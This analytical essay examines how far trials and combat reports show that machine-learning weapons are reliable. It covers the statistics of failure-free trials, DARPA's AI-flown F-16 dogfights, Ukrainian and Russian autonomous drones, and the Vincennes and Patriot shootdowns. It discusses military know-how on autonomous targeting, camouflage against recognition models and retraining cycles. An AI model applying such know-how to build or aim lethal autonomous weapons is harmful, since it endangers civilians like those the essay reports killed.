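In a weapons trial, testers give a weapon a task under conditions they have chosen and record how often it succeeds. A trial tests the whole machine, so it can reveal a slow radio link as well as a weak detector. Each attempt costs far more than testing a model on pictures, and somebody could get hurt. American trials of AI-flown fighters have gone well, and the conditions have slowly become more like war. But these trials have hardly tested how the AI copes with surprises, and drone boats have failed in trials for more ordinary reasons.

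### What 300 successes prove

Testers mostly choose conditions for safety, cost and repeatability. These are good reasons, but they all tend to keep unexpected events out of the trial. Testers need empty airspace or water, a target they can afford to lose, and weather in which they can see what happened. They also repeat the same set-up so they can tell whether a different result came from the weapon or the wind.

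Suppose a drone completes 300 independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a run is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. For a failure rate of 1 percent, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9 percent. A drone that fails more often than that would be even less likely to pass, so engineers can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about 1 percent. A handy approximation for long runs is

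upper limit on the failure rate ≈ 3 / number of trials without a failure

Lowering the limit to 0.1 percent therefore takes about 3,000 trials. One failure in the 300 trials would raise the limit from 1 percent to about 1.6 percent.

The limit applies to the average over the trial conditions. If testers divide the 300 trials equally among ten conditions, such as fog, snow and darkness, each condition gets 30 trials and the limit for each is nearly 10 percent. The higher limit matters more when the enemy can wait for fog.

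Some combat scenes will never come up in trials. If an odd scene occurs on one combat mission in 1,000, even a random sample of 300 missions from a real war would have a 74 percent chance of missing it. Trials aren't a random sample, and flying more of them over a clear desert won't show how the drone handles smoke in a town. Like the formal bounds described earlier, the 1 percent limit applies to combat only if combat resembles the trials.

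### Five simulated dogfights

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme (ACE) aimed to build pilots' trust in AI by having it fly dogfights (close-range battles between fighter aircraft). The programme began with a competition in which eight teams wrote programs to fly simulated F-16s. In *AlphaDogfight Trials*, DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) describe the competition, which their laboratory at Johns Hopkins University ran for DARPA.

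The laboratory also built practice opponents for the teams. The best of these used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a reward for good results and shifts towards the actions that bring more reward. Each new version fought older copies of itself, mostly the more skilful ones. Once it won often enough, the software stored a copy of it as a future opponent. The developers started with easier tasks and worked up to the full fight. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) describes a finalist that switched between several policies, each specialised for a different part of an engagement.

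In August 2020 the winning program, from a small company, Heron Systems, beat an expert F-16 pilot by five fights to none. The pilot flew with a virtual reality headset. The program won mainly with very accurate gun attacks as the two aircraft closed on each other. In the last fight the pilot survived these first passes with aggressive manoeuvres but still lost.

The conditions favoured the program. DeMay and colleagues acknowledge that it had "perfect state information", so it always had exact data on its opponent's position and movement. The programs also hadn't yet learned to follow safety rules, including those that keep a pilot from breaking the aircraft, according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI flown fighter jet* (2024).

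Five wins in a row are also weak evidence. They rule out only a loss rate above about 45 percent, and the pilot had little time to look for a weakness. KataGo also seemed unbeatable until attackers searched for one. The pilot may have survived longer in the fifth fight by starting to find a weakness, or just by luck.

### An AI flies a real fighter

ACE then moved to the X-62A VISTA, a heavily modified F-16 that the U.S. Air Force uses for testing. Teams usually run the software in simulation first, then connect it to real hardware, and then fly it (Search, 2025, *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning*). ACE cost tens of millions of dollars and required hundreds of specialists.

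AI agents first flew the X-62A in December 2022. DARPA (2023) reported no major problems but some differences from the simulated results, which it regarded as normal when moving to live flight. Over two weeks in September 2023, the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) describes these as the first fights in the air between an AI-flown jet and a human-piloted one. The AI began with defensive flying to build confidence in its safety, then moved on to attacks. The jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at speeds of up to 1,200 miles an hour.

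Two safety pilots aboard the X-62A monitored its systems and switched between different AI agents. Defense News reported that they never had to take over. Officials wouldn't reveal how often the AI won, and the programme's manager said the purpose was to show that they could test such agents safely. Copp (2024) reported in *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* that Frank Kendall, the Secretary of the Air Force, rode in the aircraft in May 2024 while the AI chased a crewed jet at more than 550 miles an hour. His ride shows how much the Air Force trusted the system, but one more smooth flight adds little statistical evidence of its reliability.

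The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical code over the 21 flights, according to Edwards Air Force Base. Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* adds that engineers retrained the AI daily and reprogrammed the aircraft overnight to fly the next morning. This is good evidence that people can adapt a learning system quickly, but poor evidence of how any single version performs. Twenty-one flights without a takeover would put the takeover rate below about 13 percent only if the same version had flown all of them.

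Search, an Air Force test pilot, says the flights also lacked real sensors, jamming, uncooperative opponents and any task besides air combat. The agent didn't have to find the other aircraft, because that aircraft supplied its position and movement in fewer than 100 numbers. In a war, the agent would have to work out position and movement from sensors that may produce megabits of data per second. Radar warning receivers give false alarms, and infrared cameras can lose an aircraft against the sky. Without satellite signals, the fighter's estimate of its own position may drift by 0.8 nautical miles an hour or more.

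The X-62A flights show that AI can fly a plane close to another aircraft, which few people would have assumed in 2018. But they are only weak evidence against Reid's objection, because the testers removed most of the uncertainty before take-off.

### Real sensors, and boats that stopped

Testers have since filled one of the gaps on Search's list. In April 2026, AI agents on the X-62A used an infrared sensor to find and intercept real aircraft, making 27 intercepts in eight flights (D'Urso, 2026, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*). Even if no attempt failed, 27 successes only put the failure rate below about 10.5 percent at 95 percent confidence, and only for the conditions and targets of those eight flights.

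DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent was flying a standard F-16 fitted with a conversion kit, so AI no longer needs a one-of-a-kind aircraft. A pilot stays aboard and can take back control with a switch. Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* describes AI dogfights within visual range as routine and combat at longer range as the next step. Longer-range combat is harder because it involves more uncertainty. A distant opponent appears only as a faint and possibly false signal on a sensor. DARPA plans to test several agents together with incomplete information and changing conditions. James Valpiani, who ran the programme until July, said that "many hard questions remain" about trusting AI in the fog and friction of war.

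The Air Force wants this software for more than a thousand uncrewed aircraft that would fly alongside crewed fighters. Some uncrewed aircraft have already fired live weapons. In December 2025, Boeing announced that its MQ-28 had destroyed a target drone over Australia with an air-to-air missile, working with a crewed fighter and a radar aircraft. The test shows that the parts can work together, but statistically, one success rules out only failure rates above 95 percent.

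Drone boats have had more trouble. In a U.S. Navy exercise off California in May 2025, more than a dozen boats rejected their commands and idled as a fail-safe, which left them drifting in the way of other vessels, the Wall Street Journal reported that November. In another Navy test that July, one drone boat stalled and a second ran into it and vaulted over its deck. Reuters, which reported the collision in August 2025, also described a drone boat that suddenly accelerated under tow, capsized the support boat and threw its captain into the water. Reuters attributed both accidents to a mix of software failures and human error.

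These failures came from ordinary problems, such as poor communication between programs, and not from enemy action or a situation nobody could have imagined. Trials are meant to find such problems before the boats are used in a war. The idling boats also showed that a fail-safe stop can create a danger of its own.

### Certifying something that keeps changing

Armed forces have long rated new equipment by technology readiness levels. At level 1, researchers have observed the basic principles; at level 7, a prototype has worked in an operational environment; and at level 9, the finished system has proved itself there. Browne and Bailey (2025) argue in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* that this scale suits hardware much better than AI. A model could reach level 7 and still fail on inputs unlike its training data.

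The scale works for pumps because they tend to fail in repeatable ways. If a pump runs for a month in the desert, engineers can use what they know about heat and wear to estimate how it will perform elsewhere. They have no comparable theory to predict which unfamiliar images a detector will mislabel. A successful demonstration therefore supports a narrower conclusion about a detector than about a pump, even though both receive the same rating.

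Browne and Bailey would also require an AI system to meet a minimum standard in five areas:

- whether its behaviour stays within its orders and legal limits
- whether test evidence justifies confidence in it
- who oversees it after deployment
- whether its data suit the mission
- whether its users are ready

The proposal makes it harder to hide a weak area behind a good overall rating, but it doesn't solve the problem of unlisted situations. Browne and Bailey admit that complete confidence is impossible and that an AI system may need thousands of simulated sorties.

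A second problem is time. Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Software-Defined Defence* that European forces have traditionally taken 10 to 20 years to acquire a system, while its software may need changes within days or hours. A certificate applies only to the version that testers examined. If engineers then retrain the model, they may improve its performance in snow but worsen it in fog, since the same adjustable numbers affect both. Strict testing would mean repeating the 300 trials after every update, which is 300 trials a day if the model is updated daily.

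Refusing updates isn't a safe alternative, because the enemy will keep changing tactics. Sofia and colleagues propose continuous assurance, in which developers keep collecting evidence about a system after it enters service, and incremental certification, in which each approval builds on earlier ones. Developers could rerun a large set of simulated cases after every update, including every past failure, and save live trials for the results that changed most. Rerunning cases is sensible, but it catches only the damage from an update that shows up in those cases. The proposal is also still largely a plan. Sofia and colleagues schedule adversarial testing for 2026–2027, a demonstration of incremental certification for 2027–2029 and full validation under realistic conditions for 2029–2030.

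Monitoring the weapon in use could fill some of the gaps by recording what it detected, the confidence score for each detection and when a person intervened. A sudden rise in unclear detections might show that conditions had changed. Checking whether those detections were correct is harder because of the missing feedback described earlier.

### Looking for failures on purpose

An army needs two kinds of test. A normal trial estimates how often a weapon fails. The other kind looks for conditions that make it fail, so testers may change the angle of the sun, add smoke or build a decoy. This can find failures in a day that random trials would miss for years, but it does not give a failure rate. If testers find ten disguises that fool a drone, they still do not know how often the drone will meet one. If they find none, the drone may be robust, or the testers may not have thought of the right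 disguise.

Some of this work can begin before an aircraft is built. In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) list every point at which a machine and a person exchange information, then ask what could go wrong there. For example, they ask whether a small change in the input causes a large change in the output, and whether performance falls gradually near the edge of the design conditions. They then trace each possible failure back to its causes and forward to its effects.

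Larwood and colleagues use the example of an imaginary airport, where an AI system recommends a landing order to a controller. If its recommendation keeps changing, the controller may start to ignore it or may follow it without understanding it. A drone's supervisor could react in the same two ways to a label that keeps switching between "bus" and "tank". Larwood and colleagues also suggest a warning when the system nears its operating limits, but they acknowledge that detecting this may be difficult and that there is no settled method yet for checking that the limits are right.

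In his 2016 talk, Reid complained that existing simulators were realistic in detail but designed to eliminate the unexpected. Since computing power is limited, he wanted to give up some realism for unpredictability. Programmers would put many interacting agents into a simpler world, let tactics and situations emerge instead of scripting them, and study the ones that made a machine fail. He thought such simulators would be much better at revealing what a machine is sensitive to.

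*Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026) argues the opposite, that fidelity makes simulation usable because an agent keeps more of what it learned when the simulated aircraft, sensors and weapons are close to the real ones. The X-62A's first tests support this, since flight differed little from simulation. An agent trained on a simulated aircraft with the wrong turning radius would be dangerous in a real one.

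The two positions concern different parts of a simulator, so they conflict less than they seem to. An engineer can model the aircraft accurately and still leave the enemy's behaviour open. The 2020 competition did roughly that. It used a detailed flight model of the F-16, and the best of its practice opponents developed their own tactics by fighting older copies of themselves.

Reid mentioned a project of his that had begun with the aim of discovering tactics this way, but he gave no results. It is unclear whether anyone has built the full version, in which whole scenarios emerge. Search's simulator, Tunnel, comes close in that users can change the sensors, the task or the opponent in days instead of months, because the whole program has fewer than 300 lines of code. It keeps the F-16's flight physics but reduces the world to a tunnel 1.5 nautical miles long, which the agent must fly through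 without touching the walls. Search considers copying sensor performance exactly a losing strategy when both sides keep changing their equipment. However, a person still has to write each change, so Tunnel gives up realism more for flexibility than for unpredictability.

Even the full version would have a limit that Reid's talk doesn't address. Agents in a simulator can combine its elements in ways that no programmer foresaw, as the Go attacker did using only stones.
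Finding many such combinations would be valuable, but the agents couldn't invent anything that depends on something the builders left out, such as a jammer if the software doesn't simulate radio waves.

### 270 million miles

Driverless cars have produced far more evidence about their performance than any trial of an autonomous weapon. Waymo's cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles, according to a company analysis that Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026). An event that happens once in a million miles would have occurred about 270 times over that distance. Most of those miles were on real streets, among people who weren't taking part in a test.

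Even so, several Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on a California freeway, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026, and the company paused its freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year.

The safety record and the closure are compatible because most miles are ordinary. A car can be much safer than a human on average and still handle a rare scene worse than almost any human would. Someone choosing between a Waymo and a human driver should probably care most about the average, but an enemy fighting vehicles like these would look for situations such as construction closures and deliberately create more of them.

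Waymo could also take its cars off the freeway while engineers worked on the problem, and still carry passengers on city streets. An army under attack may not have a similar option.

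## What has been observed in combat

Most of the evidence on how weapons that use machine learning perform against a real enemy comes from the war in Ukraine. Both armies jam radios, hide their vehicles and shoot drones down, which seldom happens in tests. But the autonomy they use widely is limited, mostly to terminal guidance onto a target that a person has chosen. Weapons that pick their own targets have appeared in only a handful of reported tests and attacks, and those reports are much harder to check.

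### The last 500 metres

NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test of terminal guidance in a field outside Kyiv. A pilot from The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian drone company, flew a small attack drone, carrying no explosive, with a control stick. On screen, he or she picked a target, an old car that a colleague was driving along a dirt road. A red flash showed that the onboard computer had locked on. The pilot let go of the stick, and the drone flew itself to the car. The company's system takes over for the last 500 metres, and its neural network learned from hours of combat footage to recognise vehicles, tanks and flying objects.

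A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 500 metres in 18 seconds. The car may turn or drive behind a tree in that time, but it will still be the object the pilot identified and decided to attack. Terminal guidance therefore involves much less of the uncertainty that worried Reid than a twenty-minute search by a drone on its own.

Armies want terminal guidance mainly because of jamming. Jammers are strongest close to whatever they protect, and a drone that dives low can also lose its line of sight to the pilot, so the radio link tends to fail just before impact. A drone that has locked on no longer needs it. (Some drones trail a thin fibre-optic cable instead, which radio jamming can't affect and which lets a person steer all the way, so AI isn't the only remedy.)

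In March 2025, the think tank CSIS reported in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* that autonomous navigation, which includes this final approach, had raised the share of successful strikes from about 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent. CSIS drew on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, so the figures come from people who use or sell the drones. Nobody seems to have run a controlled comparison. CSIS describes the gain as threefold to fourfold, but going from 10 to 80 percent would be eightfold, so the ranges are rough. Ukrainian forces expected a strike to land within a "reasonable radius", not on a particular part of the target.

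Even if the estimates are rough, a gain of this size matters a lot to a unit with few drones. Such a unit uses an average of 6.7 drones per hit at a 15 percent success rate, but only 1.3 at 75 percent. CSIS reports that units can often use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. That is roughly consistent with these averages, although the same people probably supplied both the success rates and the drone counts.

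The gain doesn't require a machine that aims better than a person. Suppose that 85 percent of drones get within 500 metres of the target, that the radio link then survives in only 20 percent of cases, and that a pilot with a working link hits 90 percent of the time. If the machine aims exactly as well as the pilot but needs no link, the success rates are

with a pilot: 0.85 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 15%

with terminal guidance: 0.85 × 0.9 = 77%

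These numbers are invented, but they show that the whole improvement could come from no longer needing the radio. A high hit rate in Ukraine is therefore good evidence that drones can cope with jamming, a known threat that engineers designed them to withstand. It is much weaker evidence that they can recognise a tank that looks different from last month's. Units may also save their AI drones for clear days and easy targets, which would raise the rate further.

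The rates that CSIS collected imply at most an eightfold improvement, but manufacturers sometimes claim much more. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs The Fourth Law, told NPR that AI "can make you 10,000 times more effective", though he was talking about its potential.

In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about one for every 200 that the country built that year. By January 2026, drones that finish an attack by themselves were increasingly common at the front, according to Charter 97's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times report. NV's *Fedorov says robots and drones should replace troops wherever possible* reports that a Pentagon official expected Ukraine to build 6 to 7 million small attack drones in 2026, including those without AI.

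The Institute for the Study of War (2025), an American think tank, attributes the slow start partly to the time and money AI drones require for new algorithms, considerable computing power and a lot of data. An army that needs half a million drones a month can't spend much on each one.

### New disguises, new training data

When drones recognise vehicles by their appearance, crews have a reason to change it. CSIS says AI software helps against decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye. But it also lists camouflaged and fast-moving targets among those the systems have trouble tracking, and says harsh weather can make sensors malfunction. Both statements about camouflage can be true, since a heat camera may expose a plywood tank but miss a real one under a new kind of cover.

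The distance at which drones can recognise and lock on to a target has grown from 300 metres to an average of 1 kilometre in combat, and up to 2 kilometres in the best conditions. A longer range lets a drone cross more of the jammed area by itself, but it also gives the target more time to do something unexpected. A drone flying at 100 kilometres per hour takes 72 seconds to cover 2 kilometres.

Ukrainian companies mostly train small models on small datasets. These models run on cheap chips, and engineers can retrain them quickly when the battlefield changes. Companies get footage from their own combat missions and from social media. The military can also select relevant material from the defence ministry's larger collection and let companies train on it in a protected environment. A small model is probably less robust than the large pretrained models in the experiments with changed pictures,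 but its makers can replace it sooner.

CSIS concludes that recognition models need continuous updates with real-world data as the enemy refines its disguises. Precise retraining schedules are hard to find, presumably because the enemy could use them too. The speed matters, though, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose that collecting footage of a new disguise, labelling it, retraining the model and loading it onto drones takes ten days. Suppose also that drones hit 75 percent of the time with a current model and 25 percent with an outdated one. If the enemy brings in a new disguise every 30 days, the model is outdated a third of the time, and the average hit rate is

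(2/3) × 75% + (1/3) × 25% = 58%

If a new disguise appears every ten days, the model is always outdated and the rate stays at 25 percent. The difference between the two cases comes from how fast people on the two sides work, since the drone's software is equally good in both.

Russian companies are also trying to shorten this cycle. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, from April 2026, describes upgrades to the Lancet, a widely used loitering munition. Its maker, ZALA Aero, appears to have retrained it on larger and better datasets. The drone can reportedly now aim at a vehicle's weak points instead of the vehicle as a whole.

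Another Russian company, Kronshtadt, worked with a state research institute to develop Mushtra-E, a system for automating retraining. It takes in new pictures, checks them, retrains the model and sends it back to the drones. There are versions for airbases, field units and headquarters. The system accepts pictures only from the user's own aircraft, which makes it harder for an outsider to slip in false data. But it can't keep out pictures of decoys, because those aircraft film whatever the enemy has put in the field.

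Mushtra-E may also be less capable in use than advertised. CSIS presents the company Kronshtadt as a warning about exaggerated promises. Kronshtadt had advertised drone swarms since 2021, but CSIS found no public evidence that anyone had fielded them, and the Ukrainian soldiers it spoke to had not seen any. By August 2025, industry observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy.

So in this war people do most of the adapting. They choose the target before the machine takes over, notice when drones start missing, collect new footage and retrain the model. Still, both armies have kept statistical methods useful for years against an enemy trying to defeat those methods, which counts against the broadest version of Reid's claim. The approach also resembles the barbell he recommended. The drones are cheap enough to lose, so a unit can miss a few times while it learns about a new disguise.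 That is not possible with a weapon that has to get the first encounter right.

Defenders can also beat an AI drone without fooling its camera. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026) reports that Ukrainian crews brought down an AI-guided Molniya, a cheap Russian attack drone, for the first time in July 2026. Jamming doesn't work against a drone that flies without a radio link, so the crews hit it with interceptors, which more training pictures of Ukrainian vehicles wouldn't have helped it avoid. The same types of interceptor had accounted for 43 percent of the Molniyas that Ukraine brought down in March.

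### Ten drones near Bakhmut

Unmanned weapons are not always autonomous. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and drones and no infantry. CSIS calls the attack the first fully unmanned operation, but people steered the machines remotely. Claims that a weapon has picked its own human targets are much rarer.

In March 2021 the UN Panel of Experts on Libya reported that drones and other weapons, including the Turkish-made Kargu-2, had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating troops in 2020. It described the Kargu-2 as a lethal autonomous weapon "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition". That describes what the weapon could do, but the panel did not say that any particular Kargu-2 had picked a target by itself or killed anyone. "Remotely engaged"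 could equally describe piloted drones. The manufacturer, STM, has said that an operator must approve each attack.

The Ukrainian claim is more definite. In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, told New Scientist about a single test roughly two years earlier near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. According to SOFX's *Ukraine's AI-Powered Terminator Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control*, ten quadcopters flew several kilometres to a set area and then switched to what he called "Terminator mode", in which the onboard AI searched for targets and attacked them. The drones had cut their communications link, so nobody could watch or intervene.

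Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* reports that piloted drones flew over the area afterwards, and that people concluded from their footage that the test had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck". If three of the ten drones hit one target each, the success rate was 30 percent. With so few attempts, the true rate could plausibly be from about 7 to 65 percent. The other seven may have found nothing, crashed, or attacked a target that another drone had already hit. Later footage can show a burnt truck but not what the drone's software had labelled it.

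The test also shows little about how well the drones recognize targets. Kokhanovskyy said, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". If everything in the area counts as a target, the drones never have to tell a tank from a bus, and a wrong label doesn't show up as an error. The people who chose the area had already made the hard decision about what could be attacked.

The account also comes from only one man, who builds drones for a living. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that the Ukrainian government hasn't confirmed it and probably won't, since Ukraine's official position is that it doesn't field such weapons. Some details are inconsistent. Small Wars Journal dates the test to about mid-2024, but SOFX places it during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, and the large one around Bakhmut took place in 2023. Small Wars Journal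 also says that Ukraine prohibits AI in the final stage of interception, which is hard to reconcile with the terminal guidance that dozens of Ukrainian units use.

If the test did happen, it shows how easily such an event can stay hidden. CSIS interviewed dozens of officials and manufacturers for its 2025 study and concluded that full autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield. Its sources may not have known about the test, may have kept quiet, or may not have thought a single trial counted.

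Ukraine has since been more open. In an interview published in July 2026, the former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said that its forces are testing AI systems in Crimea that select targets independently. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of later reporting by The New York Times, adds that no deaths from these attacks had been reported by late August. This could mean that the systems are cautious, aim at equipment, or mostly miss, and we can't tell which without knowing the number of flights and what the drones attacked.

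### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. One of them killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

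There is far more physical evidence for this case than for the Ukrainian test. The drone was a Molniya, flying in a group of about six, and Ukrainian officials detected no radio signals from any of them. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator. Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin modules inside, which are small computers for robotics and image recognition that cost a few hundred dollars. According to the officials, the module in the fatal drone was not encrypted, so Ukrainian experts could examine its contents. They reported finding pictures of the terrain along the route and code that specified which kinds of object the drone had been trained to recognise and attack.

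Outsiders could check some of this. Reporters from The New York Times photographed the modules in two other drones that had failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the hardware was its own. But Meduza points out that the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. The information about that drone's software comes from Ukrainian investigators.

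The missing antenna is strong evidence that nobody was steering the drone when it hit, but it doesn't show that the drone chose its own target. A cruise missile can fly to fixed coordinates without an operator, using a camera and stored terrain pictures to stay on course. The drone's computer could also be there only for navigation. The evidence for target selection on board is the code with the list of objects, which is also the hardest evidence for outsiders to verify.

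Ukrainian experts infer that an operator programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station, and that once it was near, the recognition software was to pick the exact point to strike, such as a propane tank.

The Molniya meets the American definition of an autonomous weapon if its target was the tank, because the drone selected the tank itself. If the target was the whole station, a person selected it and the drone only chose where to hit, which is closer to terminal guidance. Col. Serhiy Minaiev, the city's air defence commander, said that machines were "making decisions to strike". That is true of the last step at most, since people had already decided to attack the petrol station.

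The drone failed to clear an apartment building on its approach to the tanks, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. By the standards set out at the start, it did not complete its mission, degrade safely or stop.

The reported failure was in navigation. A low-flying drone has to know its height and position and avoid obstacles. Terrain pictures taken from above may show a roof but not the building's height. The drone may also have drifted, misjudged its height or been damaged. Whatever the cause, an apartment building in a city is a foreseeable obstacle, so the crash is poor evidence for Reid's argument about fundamental uncertainty.

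There is no public evidence that recognition failed. The software may have correctly identified a propane tank beyond the building, mistaken something else for one, or not yet found anything. Correct recognition could also have caused the crash, because detecting a tank in the image doesn't establish that the path to it is clear. The software may have locked on to a tank just visible past the building and steered the drone straight towards it.

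The drone's reported code lists what to attack, and nothing investigators have described suggests that the presence of people would have made it turn away. It would also be misleading to say that the drone failed to notice the people nearby, because that assumes it was built to look for them. Better navigation wouldn't have protected them either. If everything had gone as planned, the drone would have exploded among propane tanks at a petrol station. That might have killed more people, yet it would have counted as a success in a test of accuracy.

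Russia may have used such weapons earlier. In its April 2026 study, CSIS judged that another Russian drone, the V2U, was probably fully autonomous. Ukrainian analysts had found no parts in it for operator control, but it had enough computing power to run recognition software. V2Us had also been seen flying where navigation signals were jammed, choosing their own targets and using visual markings to coordinate in groups. CSIS wrote that Russia kept developing the V2U despite civilian casualties. That seems to conflict with Bondar's description of the Zaporizhzhia deaths as the first. However, "casualties" can mean injured people, and investigators may have been unable to link any earlier death to a particular drone's software.

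### Attempts that nobody counts

Almost everyone who supplies this evidence has a stake in it. Manufacturers want to sell drones. Ukraine wants other countries to stop the flow of chips to Russia, and reports of autonomous weapons help its case. Fedorov told The New York Times that Ukrainian drones cause about 95 percent of Russian losses along the front. That figure is one side's estimate of the other side's losses, and it includes drones that people steer by hand. These interests don't make the claims false, but an army has little reason to publicise failures, such as an AI drone attacking an empty barn.

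The weapons also destroy much of the evidence. A piloted drone sends back video until it hits or loses its link, and someone can save the recording. A drone without a link may leave no operator logs or video, as Small Wars Journal points out. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia did read data from a module, so *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) goes too far in calling it impossible to verify afterwards what such a drone saw or targeted when it flew under jamming. But a module has to survive the explosion, and it may not contain a record of the final approach.

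Russian engineers have fitted the AI Molniya drone with a separate circuit that sets off an explosion when someone opens the top cover, according to Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister. This makes even intact wreckage harder to study. Investigators therefore learn most from drones whose explosives and traps both failed, and these drones may not be typical.

Publicity also distorts the record. Suppose 20 units each test an autonomous drone, and only the four successful tests become public. Readers would see four successes and no failures from a system that works one time in five. Reports of attacks on cities have the opposite bias, because the news covers a drone that kills three people but not one that crashes in a field.

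Even the Zaporizhzhia crash can't be turned into a failure rate. Ukraine says Russia had been testing autonomous drones there since May, and they came in waves, but the number of flights isn't public. One fatal crash would be 5 percent of 20 flights or 0.05 percent of 2,000. Successful strikes don't help establish the total, because from the ground an autonomous drone's strike looks much like any other.

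## What accident reports show

Accidents with automated weapons often leave a better record than deliberate attacks, because a government that shoots down an airliner or its own aircraft usually has to explain why. The warship, missile batteries and early-warning satellites in the three older cases below ran on rules that engineers had written, not on modern machine learning, so these cases are evidence about automation and people in unforeseen conditions, not about neural networks. The newest case, from 2026, involved a chatbot, which is a neural network, but no weapon that picks its own targets.

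### A climbing airliner

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civilian and military aircraft shared. About seven minutes later the ship fired two missiles at the Airbus and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's crew thought the airliner was an F-14 fighter diving to attack them.

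The ship's Aegis system, which combines radar and computers to track many aircraft at once, had recorded something different. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's official investigation found that the plane was at 10,000 feet and climbing, inside its air corridor, at 400 to 475 miles an hour, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had first told the public that it was diving from between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, outside the corridor, at more than 500 miles an hour. All of these mistakes, which the ship's computer records helped correct, made the decision to fire look more reasonable.

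The equipment made it easier for the crew to get the climb wrong, even though its data were correct and Time's title, *Blaming Men Not Machines*, put the fault on people. The ship's large screens didn't show altitude. To tell whether the plane was climbing, a sailor had to read its altitude as a number on a small display and compare it with earlier readings. An operator also reported a military transponder code. It probably came from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because the receiver was still pointed at the airfield after the airliner had left.

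Later analysts suggested a further cause. Two American ships had given the airliner different track numbers, and when their systems merged the records, one of the numbers was reassigned to a distant aircraft that was descending. Anyone who entered the old number would have got that aircraft's altitude instead of the airliner's.

The designers of Aegis had mainly prepared for Soviet bombers and missiles attacking a fleet on the open ocean, where almost anything flying fast towards a ship would be hostile. That assumption failed in the Gulf, where the airliner was in a twenty-mile-wide commercial corridor leading straight to Dubai, as the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655* describes. An airliner near an airport is a foreseeable event.

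Captain Will Rogers knew that the aircraft had come from an airfield with fighters and hadn't answered his ship's radio warnings. Most of those warnings went out on a military frequency that airliners don't monitor. Rogers also knew that a year earlier an Iraqi aircraft had hit the USS Stark, which failed to defend itself, and killed 37 sailors. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* quotes Crowe as saying that Rogers "never received the clear evidence that he thought he needed" to rule out an attack. So Rogers would fire unless something showed that the plane was harmless, and his crew misread the display that could have shown this.

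When Rogers ordered the launch, the plane was nine miles away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*. At its speed, that was more than a minute's flight. Two careful altitude readings a few seconds apart would have shown that it was climbing. The captain of the USS Sides, a frigate nearby, had tracked the same plane and judged it no threat.

Nobody was disciplined for shooting down Iran Air Flight 655. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) opens with a memorandum that withdraws the one administrative censure an earlier reviewer had approved. But the Pentagon planned to change the displays and give Aegis operators psychological tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. The plan to change the displays suggests that the equipment played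 some part in the downing.

### Two friendly aircraft

On 23 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, an American Patriot air defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found that the Patriot's software had classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Patriot crew believed their own radar was the target.

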